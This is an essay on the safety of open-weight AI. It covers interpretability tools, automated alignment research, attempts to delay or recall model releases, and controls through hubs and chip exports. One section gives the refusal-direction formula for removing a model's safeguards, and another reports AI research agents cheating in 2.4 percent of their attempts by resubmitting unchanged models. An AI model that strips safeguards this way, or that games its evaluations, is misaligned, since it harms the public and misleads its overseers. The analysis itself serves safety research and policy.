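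Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes to try to work out how it reaches its answers. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens for this work after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, because he found the public tools for independent research frustrating. TransformerLens records a model's internal activity and lets the user edit, remove or replace any part of it while the model runs. Nanda modeled its main features on Garcon, a tool that Anthropic used internally.

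A single number inside a model often responds to several unrelated ideas, so reading the numbers directly isn't very informative. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler model to translate them. It takes a list of numbers *h* from one point in the original model and calculates

*z* = *f*(*Wh* + *b*),

where *W* and *b* are learned during the second model's training and *f* typically turns negative results into zero. The new list, *z*, is often 32 times as long as *h*, but almost all of its entries are zero for any given text. Each entry, or feature, then tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as the end of a plural subject.

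Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, present software that finds which features led to a particular answer. A researcher uses it as follows:

1. Enter a prompt and record which features become active.
2. Calculate how strongly each feature affects later features and the answer, and discard the weakest links.
3. Look at the texts that activate each remaining feature most, guess what it represents, and group similar features together.
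4. Change the activity of a group and see whether the answer changes as expected.

When a prompt asks for the currency used in Manchester, a group of features connected with the United Kingdom becomes active and the model answers GBP. If a researcher multiplies the activity of those features by minus two and adds strong activity in features connected with India, the model answers INR instead. This is good evidence that the model uses these features to choose the currency. Setting the British features to zero should in theory have been enough, but minus two gave cleaner results, probably because the features don't capture everything the model uses to represent the country.

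A safety researcher could use the same steps to find out what makes a model lie or refuse a request, but the work would be slow. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to analyze one prompt. Hanna and colleagues warn that the method often misses how a model selects which earlier words to attend to, and may leave some of the model's activity unexplained.

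Circuit-tracer is hard to classify as either an open-community project or a company one. Anthropic researchers published the underlying method on their Transformer Circuits Thread site, and Hanna and Piotrowski wrote the software during an Anthropic fellowship. But it runs on TransformerLens by default, and people can use it in a web browser through Neuronpedia, a site created by the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin.

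Lin started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference guide to the inside of GPT-2. It was once a game in which players explained what parts of the model responded to. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. He closed the game in 2024 to focus on serving researchers.

By late 2026, Neuronpedia covered 40 models, all with downloadable weights, and companies had trained 37 of them. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, but it helps fund the site and has published several of its research tools there. A company that opposes releasing its best models needs someone else's open weights if it wants outsiders to try its methods.

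Keeping such tools up to date is a lot of work. Contributors to TransformerLens used to rewrite each new type of model by hand, and the library fell behind the models people wanted to study. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a new version that works with the models' original code and supports about 9,000 models. A widely used safety tool can also depend heavily on whether one person has time for it. Jonah Larson became the primary maintainer of TransformerLens only in February 2026, when his predecessor needed to step back.

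### Tools that companies and governments gave away

Companies wrote much of the moderation software that open projects now offer. ROOST, a nonprofit that develops free safety tools, bought technology from a start-up called Cove and used it to build Coop, which helps moderators review reported content. ROOST also helped Discord publish Osprey, which helps moderators investigate suspicious activity and act on it. ROOST released version 1.0 of Coop in June 2026, promoting mainly its child safety features.

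ROOST also worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that sorts content by a platform's own written rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it when a platform has too few examples to train a separate filter for each kind of harm. A small image hub could run it without sending users' messages to another company.

Britain's AI Security Institute developed Inspect, a free toolkit for writing and running safety tests. Petri, which Anthropic first released, now runs on Inspect. Petri uses one AI model to put another through difficult conversations and look for bad behavior.

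| Tool | Who made it | Outside help |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | EleutherAI | Computing power from Stability AI |
| Evaluation harness | EleutherAI | Contributors from companies and universities |
| TransformerLens | Neel Nanda and later maintainers | Design ideas from Anthropic |
| Neuronpedia | Johnny Lin | Funding from Anthropic and several charities |
| circuit-tracer | Anthropic fellows | TransformerLens and Neuronpedia |
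| Coop and Osprey | Cove and Discord | ROOST made or helped make them public |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Testing and documentation with ROOST |
| Inspect | The British government | Outside contributors |

Open communities have been best at building resources that many researchers share. They have done less of the expensive work, and several of their tools began as a company's idea. Their contribution is still substantial, because outsiders can't use an interpretability method to check Anthropic's conclusions if only Anthropic has access to it.

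### Findings that depended on open weights

Open weights are sometimes given too much credit for discoveries such as emergent misalignment, in which models trained on insecure code gave malicious advice. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, mainly in OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, which they trained through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. They also found it in an open Qwen model, but they could have discovered it without an open model.

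To explain the effect, researchers have to look inside the model, and only OpenAI could do that with GPT-4o. In work hosted on Neuronpedia, Andy Arditi looks for features of a "misaligned persona" in open-weight models, where anyone can check them.

Experiments that change a model's weights need access to them even more. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, devised a training method, applied it to the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and shared the result with the others. The agents weren't allowed to use the test questions or copy a stronger model's answers.

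There were three to five tests for each problem. The score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new result − original result) ÷ (1 − original result).

If a model gave honest answers 60 percent of the time and training raised this to 80 percent, the score was one half. Chen and colleagues combined the scores using a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on just one test got zero overall.

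For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. On the seven problems for which 28 human researchers proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favored the agents, because they tried about 150 methods per problem while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

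Anthropic led this research, and volunteers didn't train any of the five models the agents worked on. But a small open group could afford to repeat it. Chen and colleagues estimate that running an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus processor rental. Sharing results also seemed to help. In one comparison, agents that could read each other's findings achieved 23.3 percent of the possible improvement, while agents that couldn't achieved 17.1 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance.

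### Whether results from small models carry over

The models in this research are very small by current standards. Chen's agents mostly worked on models with two to seven billion weights, and circuit-tracer has been tested on models with up to 14 billion. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, 200 times as many as the largest of these. Some dangers might not appear in small models. For example, researchers can't test whether a model would hide a plan lasting several days if it can't carry one out.

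Researchers who study only small models can miss behavior that appears in larger ones. In the Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion weights, accuracy on some tasks began to depend on how often the relevant terms had appeared in the training text, but only after 45 percent of training was complete. The smaller models mostly didn't show this pattern.

Chen and colleagues found some evidence that fixes carry over to somewhat larger models, as the improvements from their best methods held in models up to 4.7 times as large. They also gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's score on Petri's tests to 65 percent. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72 percent.

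The Opus result is encouraging, but it shows only that automated research can work on a large model. It doesn't show that fixes found in small models will work on large ones, because Sonnet 5 searched for a new solution instead of reusing the earlier methods. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether any of the fixes would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Only Anthropic could have run the Opus experiment, because nobody else has an unfinished copy of the model.

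Large open models weaken the objection. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study a model near the frontier. But those researchers need expensive hardware, and some major open-weight developers don't promise not to take legal action against people who test their models in good faith.

### Tools that also help remove safeguards

Research on refusals shows how closely defense and attack can be related. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the internal activity of open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gave them a direction, *r*, that was closely connected with refusing. If *x* is the model's activity at some point and *r* has length one, the model can be made to stop refusing by replacing *x* with

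*x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*.

The term *x* · *r* measures how much of the activity lies along the refusal direction, and the subtraction removes all of it. Adding activity along *r* instead can make a model refuse even harmless requests.

Chen's agents edited the refusal direction to make models harder to trick into helping with harmful requests. Hobbyists use the same discovery to produce models that refuse almost nothing, and TransformerLens makes this kind of edit easy to try. Someone could probably also reverse the automated search by rewarding agents for making a model more deceptive, and if those agents had open weights, their developer couldn't cut them off.

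This doesn't make publishing the refusal research a mistake. Ordinary fine-tuning could already remove a model's safeguards cheaply, so the new method mainly made removing them more convenient. Defenders also learned from it how shallow the safeguards were. The balance of harm and benefit could be much worse for research that defeated a safeguard nobody yet knew how to bypass cheaply, such as thorough filtering of the training data.

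### Whether people who release models use the tools

Developers of open models don't necessarily use the safety tools that others publish. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten widely downloaded open models released in 2025, each from a different organization. Six reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. Only the report for OpenAI's gpt-oss described tests of what people could do by tampering with the model. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or helping others trace its copies.

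Developers may have done safety work they didn't report, and some publish separate filters that others can run alongside their models. But these developers were major organizations with professional staff. It is much less clear how many makers of derivative models test for safety, and many of them write very little about their models, which is not encouraging.

Cost is probably a smaller obstacle to testing small models than lack of incentive. The harness and Inspect are free, and someone who can afford to fine-tune a model can usually afford to ask it a few hundred questions before and after. But a hobbyist gains little from testing, and a bad result might put people off downloading the model.

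Hugging Face or an outside group could run the tests instead. Casper and colleagues consider testing thousands of models an unsolved problem, particularly if the tests include attempts to tamper with each one. A simpler check of only the most popular models would be more manageable. The top 200 receive almost half of all downloads on Hugging Face, so testing them would cover a large share of what people use and could catch accidentally weakened safeguards. It would do much less about safeguards removed on purpose, because the people who download those models already know the safeguards are gone.

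## What happened when developers and maintainers tried to stop

A safety test is useful only if somebody acts on a bad result. Before publishing a model, a developer can delay the release or refuse to publish. Afterward, it can only try to recall the model by deleting its own copy and asking others to delete theirs. People and companies have tried all three, for reasons ranging from fear of misuse to a missed item on a checklist.

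### Connor Leahy and the two copies of GPT-2

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full 1.5-billion-weight model for spam and fake news. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem.

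Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, trained his own copy of GPT-2 within months. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on it. Google lent him the processors for free. He announced that he would publish the weights on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

Three people from OpenAI talked with Leahy for an hour and didn't convince him. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, then persuaded him not to publish, using an argument that had little to do with GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that somebody will someday build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers should already be in the habit of waiting when a colleague raises a safety concern. According to *the hacker learns to trust*, a LessWrong post about the episode,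 Shlegeris confirmed that he wouldn't have contacted Leahy if the plan had not been public.

A commenter on that post called the decision purely symbolic because Leahy's copy had turned out to be weak. In *Addendum*, Leahy reports that on one test of predicting text, OpenAI's model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among nine equally likely options, and his was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 109. He doubted that his model wrote as well as even the smallest version of OpenAI's. But he thought he had found the faults and could easily fix them, and he chose not to. He therefore gave up somewhat more than the commenter suggested, although he had already published his training code and a medium-sized model.

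That August, two master's students at Brown University published a copy that worked. It predicted text about as well as OpenAI's model on most tests. Google again provided the computing, which *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) valued at about $50,000. The students had never worked on language models before, and they took this as evidence that many others could do the same. They also argued that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders.

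The Brown copy appeared about seven weeks after Leahy had planned to publish his. Leahy's copy was weak, so his refusal to publish it may not have delayed anything. OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model delayed a working public copy by six months. OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Jack Clark, one of the people from OpenAI who had talked with Leahy, looked back on the decision in 2024. He drew a comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about the timing (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison adds that training a GPT-2-class model cost around $20 by then, though that figure probably refers to the smallest version.

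### Joseph Redmon leaves YOLO

Joseph Redmon went further than Leahy, who had held back a single model, and gave up computer vision research altogether. He was the main creator of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), software that finds and labels objects in images fast enough for live video. In his 2018 paper on the third version, he raised doubts about its uses and noted that the military paid for much computer vision research and that he himself had funding from the US Office of Naval Research and Google. In February 2020 he wrote on Twitter that he had stopped his research because he could no longer ignore the military uses and the threat to privacy.

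Version 4 came out nine weeks later. Its lead author, Alexey Bochkovskiy, had maintained his own fork of Redmon's code for years and worked with two researchers in Taiwan. The company Ultralytics released a model it called YOLOv5 that June, and other teams have since published many more versions under the YOLO name. Redmon had put his code in the public domain, so none of them needed his consent. He said that people were by then using Bochkovskiy's version instead of his.

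YOLOv4 came out nine weeks after Redmon quit, so Bochkovskiy had probably already started work on it, and it might have appeared on the same date either way. Redmon never asked anyone else to stop. The field lost a talented researcher, and nobody can say how much faster it would have moved with him. Still, the episode shows that a project may depend little on its founder once other people know the code.

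### Weights that nobody could take back

The dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5 was about who had the right to hold it back. Researchers at Runway and a Munich university had developed the model, and Stability AI had paid for the computing. By autumn 2022, Stability AI was delaying the release of version 1.5. Daniel Jeffries, an executive there, said this was because regulators and the public wanted the company to do more to prevent illegal and harmful uses.

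Runway published the weights on October 20. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take them down, calling them a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied publicly that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for donating computing power. Stability AI dropped its request within about a day. The failure to delay the release had lasting consequences, because people who made explicit images kept using this version after Stability AI cleaned the training data for its successor.

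Meta had clearer authority over the first LLaMA, a large language model it announced on February 24, 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved. A week later somebody posted them on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which let users share the files directly with one another. This fits the unilateralist's curse, since one person was enough to undo Meta's policy. Meta sent legal notices to websites that hosted copies or download tools, but people had already started building on the model.

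Researchers at Stanford, which had legitimate access to LLaMA, spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest version to follow instructions. They put a demo of the resulting model, Alpaca, online in March and closed it about a week later because it was costly to run and its filters were weak. This ended public use of their copy, which ran on machines they controlled. Their code and training data stayed public, and others used them to make similar models. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

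Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2 is the simplest case of an attempted recall. A team at the company published the model under the Apache license on April 15, 2024, and removed it within about a day. The team apologized on Twitter, saying it had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. It promised to republish the model after testing, but appears never to have done so. Other users had saved the weights and soon uploaded them under their own names, which the license allowed. Microsoft had not said the model was dangerous, so these users may have seen little reason not to share it.

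### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks of security checks. The model had become better at attacking software than the company expected. It scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and 78.0 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.

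Z.ai called the new ability "emergent". KrASIA explains it as a side effect of longer and more varied training in software engineering. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had also trained the model on security tasks to make it better at finding flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reconciles the two accounts by explaining that Z.ai meant to improve the model's ability to find flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew much more than planned. This makes Z.ai's surprise more believable, though a similar jump should be easier to foresee next time.

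Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Wagner saw this as a sign that risk management in China was maturing. Concordia AI had written a risk framework with Z.ai, so he was not entirely independent.

During the two weeks, selected security partners tested the model under controlled conditions. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. But only the trained refusals would ship with the weights, and the company acknowledged it couldn't control how people used the model after release. Three days into the delay, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably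 make the threat grow much faster.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on August 28, as planned. Unsloth put compressed copies online the same day, the smallest 217 gigabytes. In IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), Li Zixuan of Z.ai says the two-week delay was added for a comprehensive security assessment. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) concluded that outsiders couldn't judge what the delay had achieved.

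After the model was published, CAISI rated it in September as the open-weight model most capable of hacking. At the end of that month, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, who had bypassed its safeguards with simple techniques, judged that it made malicious users significantly more capable, while also helping defenders. In October the security firm Irregular found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in some tests, AsiaOne reported. Anthropic is a competitor, but the findings are consistent and suggest that two weeks of work did little to strengthen the safeguards released with the weights.

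The two-week delay might still have helped defenders if the security partners used it to find and fix flaws. Z.ai said that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, but it published those figures on the day it announced the delay, so they reflect earlier work. A browser maker can ship a fix within two weeks, but it would take far longer for every hospital to install one. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview had given defenders more than four months before a comparable open model arrived.

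Cornelißen doubts that the release lowered the barrier for attackers as much as the headlines suggested, because anyone who can afford the hardware could also pay $20 for access to a closed model. But the closed model's provider can close that customer's account, which isn't possible with someone who runs GLM-5.3 at home.

Z.ai announced roughly when it would publish before it had finished its checks, and it doesn't seem to have said what result would make it cancel. Such a delay can reduce the harm from a release, but it doesn't change the decision to release. The developer of a near-AGI model would need to plan beforehand what to do if the model failed its checks after two weeks.

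### Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max

Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on November 16, 2026, only as a service on its own machines. It had published the weights of only one earlier Max model, Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users. Keeping Qwen4-Max closed was a return to Alibaba's older practice, although Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the closed release with earlier Qwen flagships.

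In its announcement, Alibaba promised open weights for smaller Qwen4 models but didn't mention Max's weights, so it gave no reason for keeping them closed. The likely reason is money. On the company's own test of office work, Qwen4-Max cost $1.67 per task, down from $4.43 for its predecessor, and a company that has made its best model that much cheaper to use has little reason to let rivals host it. With the weights closed, nobody outside Alibaba can change them to remove the model's safeguards.

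Open communities lost less than it might seem, because they still had Qwen3.8-Max, which is the same size as Qwen4-Max at 2.4 trillion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had published 12 days earlier. *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Alibaba's claim that its model beat Kimi K3.1 Pro at coding. But Qwen4-Max led on only four of the 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's announcement, and Kimi was among the models that led on the others.

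### How long restraint lasts

| Case | What the maker tried | What others did | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 copy (2019) | Leahy refused to publish | Two students published another copy | 7 weeks past his planned date |
| YOLO (2020) | Redmon quit | Others published version 4 | 9 weeks |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | Stability AI delayed, then sought a recall | Runway published it and kept it online | Recall request dropped in about a day |
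| LLaMA (2023) | Meta limited access to researchers | Someone leaked the weights | 1 week |
| WizardLM-2 (2024) | Microsoft recalled it | Users uploaded saved copies | Hardly at all |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Z.ai delayed | Outsiders waited for the release | 2 weeks, as planned |
| Qwen4-Max (2026) | Alibaba refused to publish | Users had other open models | Still closed in early December |

The recalls failed because other people already had copies and wanted to keep them. Z.ai and Alibaba kept their weights on their own machines and delayed release for as long as they chose. Meta shared its weights with many researchers and lost control of them within a week. Only whoever holds all the copies of a model can delay or refuse its release, and for a large model that is nearly always a company.

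A refusal also doesn't stop others from building a substitute, and the time it gains depends on how many of them can. Suppose *n* groups could independently build an equivalent model, each taking *T* months on average, with a constant chance of finishing each month. The first would finish in *T*/*n* months on average. With ten groups and an average of 12 months each, that is 1.2 months, and one group's refusal would add only about four days. With three groups, one refusal would lengthen the wait from four months to six.

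GPT-2 resembled the larger group, since a student could reproduce it with donated processors. Training a near-AGI model from scratch would probably be closer to the smaller one, at least at first, so one developer's refusal could matter much more than Leahy's did. The estimate assumes that the others don't change their plans, but a refusal might persuade some of them to stop, or lead them to hurry because a competitor has dropped out.

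Cases like these also make restraint look less effective than it is. If a developer quietly abandons a dangerous model and nobody else builds it, there may be no public record. If 90 of 100 such decisions held unnoticed and ten failed publicly, anyone collecting examples would find only the ten failures and conclude that restraint never works. Leahy's decision is on record because he had already announced the release. The developers who postponed software for tracking garment workers until the client gave up are known only because two researchers happened to interview them.

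Restraint can also be overcounted, because some projects stop for lack of money or interest and their makers may later describe this as caution. Alibaba hasn't claimed a safety motive for Qwen4-Max, but observers could easily credit it with one. Nobody has a sample of stopped projects good enough to correct for either error or can estimate how often restraint succeeds, though the public cases are better evidence of how it fails.

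### Rules for stopping

Leahy decided by talking with people he respected. A community would need a rule to stop reliably, and no large open community seems to have adopted a binding one. The closest is a statement in EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which defends the group's plan to publish a counterpart to GPT-3. EleutherAI argued that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 had come from the paper that described it, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. It also argued that models of that size seemed safe enough to study, since GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe. But it said it would not publish "a truly unprecedentedly large model", with perhaps a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it was capable of.

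This principle is sensible and fits the one that persuaded Leahy, but it would be hard to apply as a rule. A quadrillion is about 360 times the number of weights in Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the example covers no model that anyone is known to have built. Size is also a poor measure of danger. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, but further training alone more than doubled its score at building attacks. A rule based on size would have treated the two alike. A better rule would set the limit by what a model can do in tests, including after someone has removed its refusals and trained it for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The community would also have to choose the tests and the testers before it had a popular model to defend.

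Binding people who disagree is harder. A license could in theory require all users to stop if a named body declared the model too dangerous. But a model with such a license would not count as open source, and the requirement would be as hard to enforce as any other restriction on downloaded weights.

Z.ai's license for GLM-5.3 shows how far such terms might realistically reach. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes a broad right to use and modify the model, with one condition. A company that sells others access to the model, with meaningful control over how it runs, must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion in a year. Such companies are few, easy to find, and have much to lose in court. The condition does nothing to stop a criminal from running the model on a rented server. A similar clause could let a developer tell the largest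 hosts to stop, which would reduce use of the model without ending it.

A rule binds a fork more firmly if it controls something that the people who fork can't copy. Before release that could be the weights themselves. Pluralis, which splits a model among the machines that train it, offers one way to do this without a company in charge. Suppose a network divides a model into 20 parts, gives each part to three participants and then votes to stop. Those who want to carry on need at least one willing holder for every part. If each participant is willing with independent probability *q*, the chance that they can assemble the whole model is

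(1 − (1 − *q*)³)^20.

| Share willing to defy the vote | Chance they can assemble the model |
|---|---|
| 30% | About 1 in 4,500 |
| 50% | 7% |
| 70% | 58% |

If a model could be downloaded whole, one person with a copy would be enough to keep it in use. Splitting it among participants so that none of them holds all of it prevents this, unless the organizers have saved a complete copy, someone buys enough places in the network, or participants secretly share their parts during training. Volunteers would also have to contribute without being able to inspect or use the whole model, which takes away much of what attracts people to open projects. The network could offer to publish the complete weights once the model passes its tests.

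## Whether hubs, chip suppliers and governments can stop a model's spread

A community that votes to stop can't bind the members who disagree, so a lasting halt would have to come from outside. Open communities need websites to host their files, companies to sell or rent them processors, and governments to let them operate. Each has power over different people, and most can act either before a model's weights become public or afterward, but not both.

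| Point of control | Whom it binds | What it can halt | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | People who use that site | Easy downloads | After release |
| Chip rules | Companies that buy or rent many processors | Training of a new base model | Before release |
| Orders to a developer | The company that holds the weights | Access to the model, or its release | Before release |
| EU duties | Developers of large models | Release of a model that breaks the rules | Mostly before release |
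| License terms | Businesses worth suing | Some commercial uses | After release |
| Liability | Businesses that sell products | Careless use | After harm |

### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits content that is designed to damage or break into computer systems, or that tries to generate malicious code. Such content is "subject to immediate action", according to the policy as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service. Hugging Face can also take down other models case by case as new risks appear, but ConductAtlas notes that the policy gives no criteria for this and doesn't promise uploaders any notice.

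The word "designed" makes the policy hard to apply. A model that has lost its refusals will write malware for anyone who asks, but it will also help a security tester or a crime novelist. In *Announcing our new Community Policy*, Hugging Face argued that judging a model's risks takes more analysis than judging static content. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool that removes refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

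In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later, the site still hosted another version from the same uploader that didn't refuse requests. A different uploader offered a version "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose makers claimed to have tested it by having it produce ransomware and programs that record keystrokes. This version seems to be as clear a violation as the one the company removed. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed only one. Perhaps somebody complained about that model and not the others, since the company also mostly waited for complaints before acting on deepfake tools.

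An uploader can also evade a rule about declared purpose by describing the same weights more blandly. Removing models openly intended for crime still has some value. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, pointed out that a determined criminal could remove a model's safeguards without help, but that this is quite different from offering the result to everyone.

Uploading a model to a hub makes it public, so the hub nearly always acts too late to prevent the release. Few people upload models with hundreds of billions of weights, so a hub could review those before making them public. A developer that didn't want to wait could publish the model on its own website, though fewer people would probably find it there.

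### Nvidia as the hub's owner

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, which more than 200,000 companies use. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would keep supporting models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia's processors to use it. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep that promise, because people who download open models need processors to run them, and Nvidia sells processors. For the same reason, Nvidia is unlikely to start deleting popular models on its own initiative.

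But the purchase could make the hub easier for Washington to influence. Nvidia needs export licenses to sell many of its best chips abroad, so it has more to lose from a quarrel with the government than Hugging Face did alone. It is unclear whether any official would use that leverage. Huang's promise of openness also may not hold, since he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

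### Copies that no host can delete

Some people are already preparing for a hub to delete more models. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* describes a site whose users keep copies of open models and pass them directly to one another, so there is "no single host to shut down". The site lists more than 669,000 of Hugging Face's models as eligible, just over a fifth of the total.

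Many models are shared this way, but few people share each one. Most of the trending models on Pirate Face's front page had between one and nine people sharing them. Qwen3.8-27B had seven, and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which takes up 765 gigabytes, had one. If each person had an independent 50 percent chance of stopping within a year, a model with one sharer would have a 50 percent chance of disappearing from the network, and a model with seven would have a less than 1 percent chance. Even then, anyone with a private copy could start sharing it again.

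Pirate Face also still depends on Hugging Face, because users can submit only models that are already there. The site plans to let people publish directly. Until it does, Hugging Face can keep a model out of the archive by refusing the upload, but a model it deletes after a week might already have been archived. Screening uploads would therefore do more to limit a model's spread than deleting them later. Closing Pirate Face would do much less, since Meta's first LLaMA spread among users in 2023 without any such archive.

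### Processors are harder to copy

A model's weights cost almost nothing to copy, but only a few companies can make the processors that train a large model. The United States has restricted sales of the best processors to China since 2022. Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries, which could increase China's computing power by at least 60 percent in 2026, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the think tank IAPS on a bill in Congress. The bill would let the Commerce Department control cloud services, which the department has not considered within its existing powers.

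A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses remote access to advanced AI chips by regulating the chips instead of the computing service. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to circumvent the limits on shipping chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers these chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

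"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The number of units for a chip is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives

1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units,

so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. If they ran at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, they would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, a little under half of what Epoch AI thinks Kimi K2.5 took to train. Below the limit, a Chinese company could still rent enough to fine-tune almost any open model, but it would struggle to train its next flagship this way.

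Data centers that already supply more than this have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions", which presumably means they might not get their next chips. Sites that share work as a single unit count together. A company could try renting from several unconnected owners and joining the machines with the methods volunteers use, but there may be legal disputes over whether that makes the sites "linked".

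Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are probably the best chokepoint available. The November rule could delay Moonshot or Z.ai in developing new models, but it doesn't affect the models they have already published or stop an American company from publishing its own.

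Chips could in principle also be a point of control after release, because someone who has the weights still needs a processor to run them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes processors that keep a verifiable record of training runs and limit the computing available to jobs without such a record. This might restrict people whom no hub or license can. But millions of AI processors without these features are already in use, and so are gaming computers that can run a compressed Qwen3.8-27B. Many people in open communities also fear processors that report on their owners. Gomes counts older hardware and civil liberties among the problems such a plan would have to solve.

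### Orders to withhold a model

The order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was the first American export control on an AI model itself, according to Lawfare. Officials worried that there might be a way around the models' hacking safeguards. The next day, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could download it and run it on its own machines. The government lifted the order after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

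*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) treats the reversal as a sign that such an order is hard to sustain while comparable abilities are available elsewhere. That conclusion seems premature. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as a closed model four months older, and the first open model known to match Mythos 5 came out only in November. The order also ended after Anthropic had made changes, so it may have achieved part of its purpose.

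Such an order works because one company holds every copy. If the law allowed it, an order could also stop an American developer from publishing weights, since the developer holds every copy until then. A January 2025 rule restricted exports of the largest models' weights but exempted open-weight models, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and the chip rule of November 2026 deleted the export category for weights.

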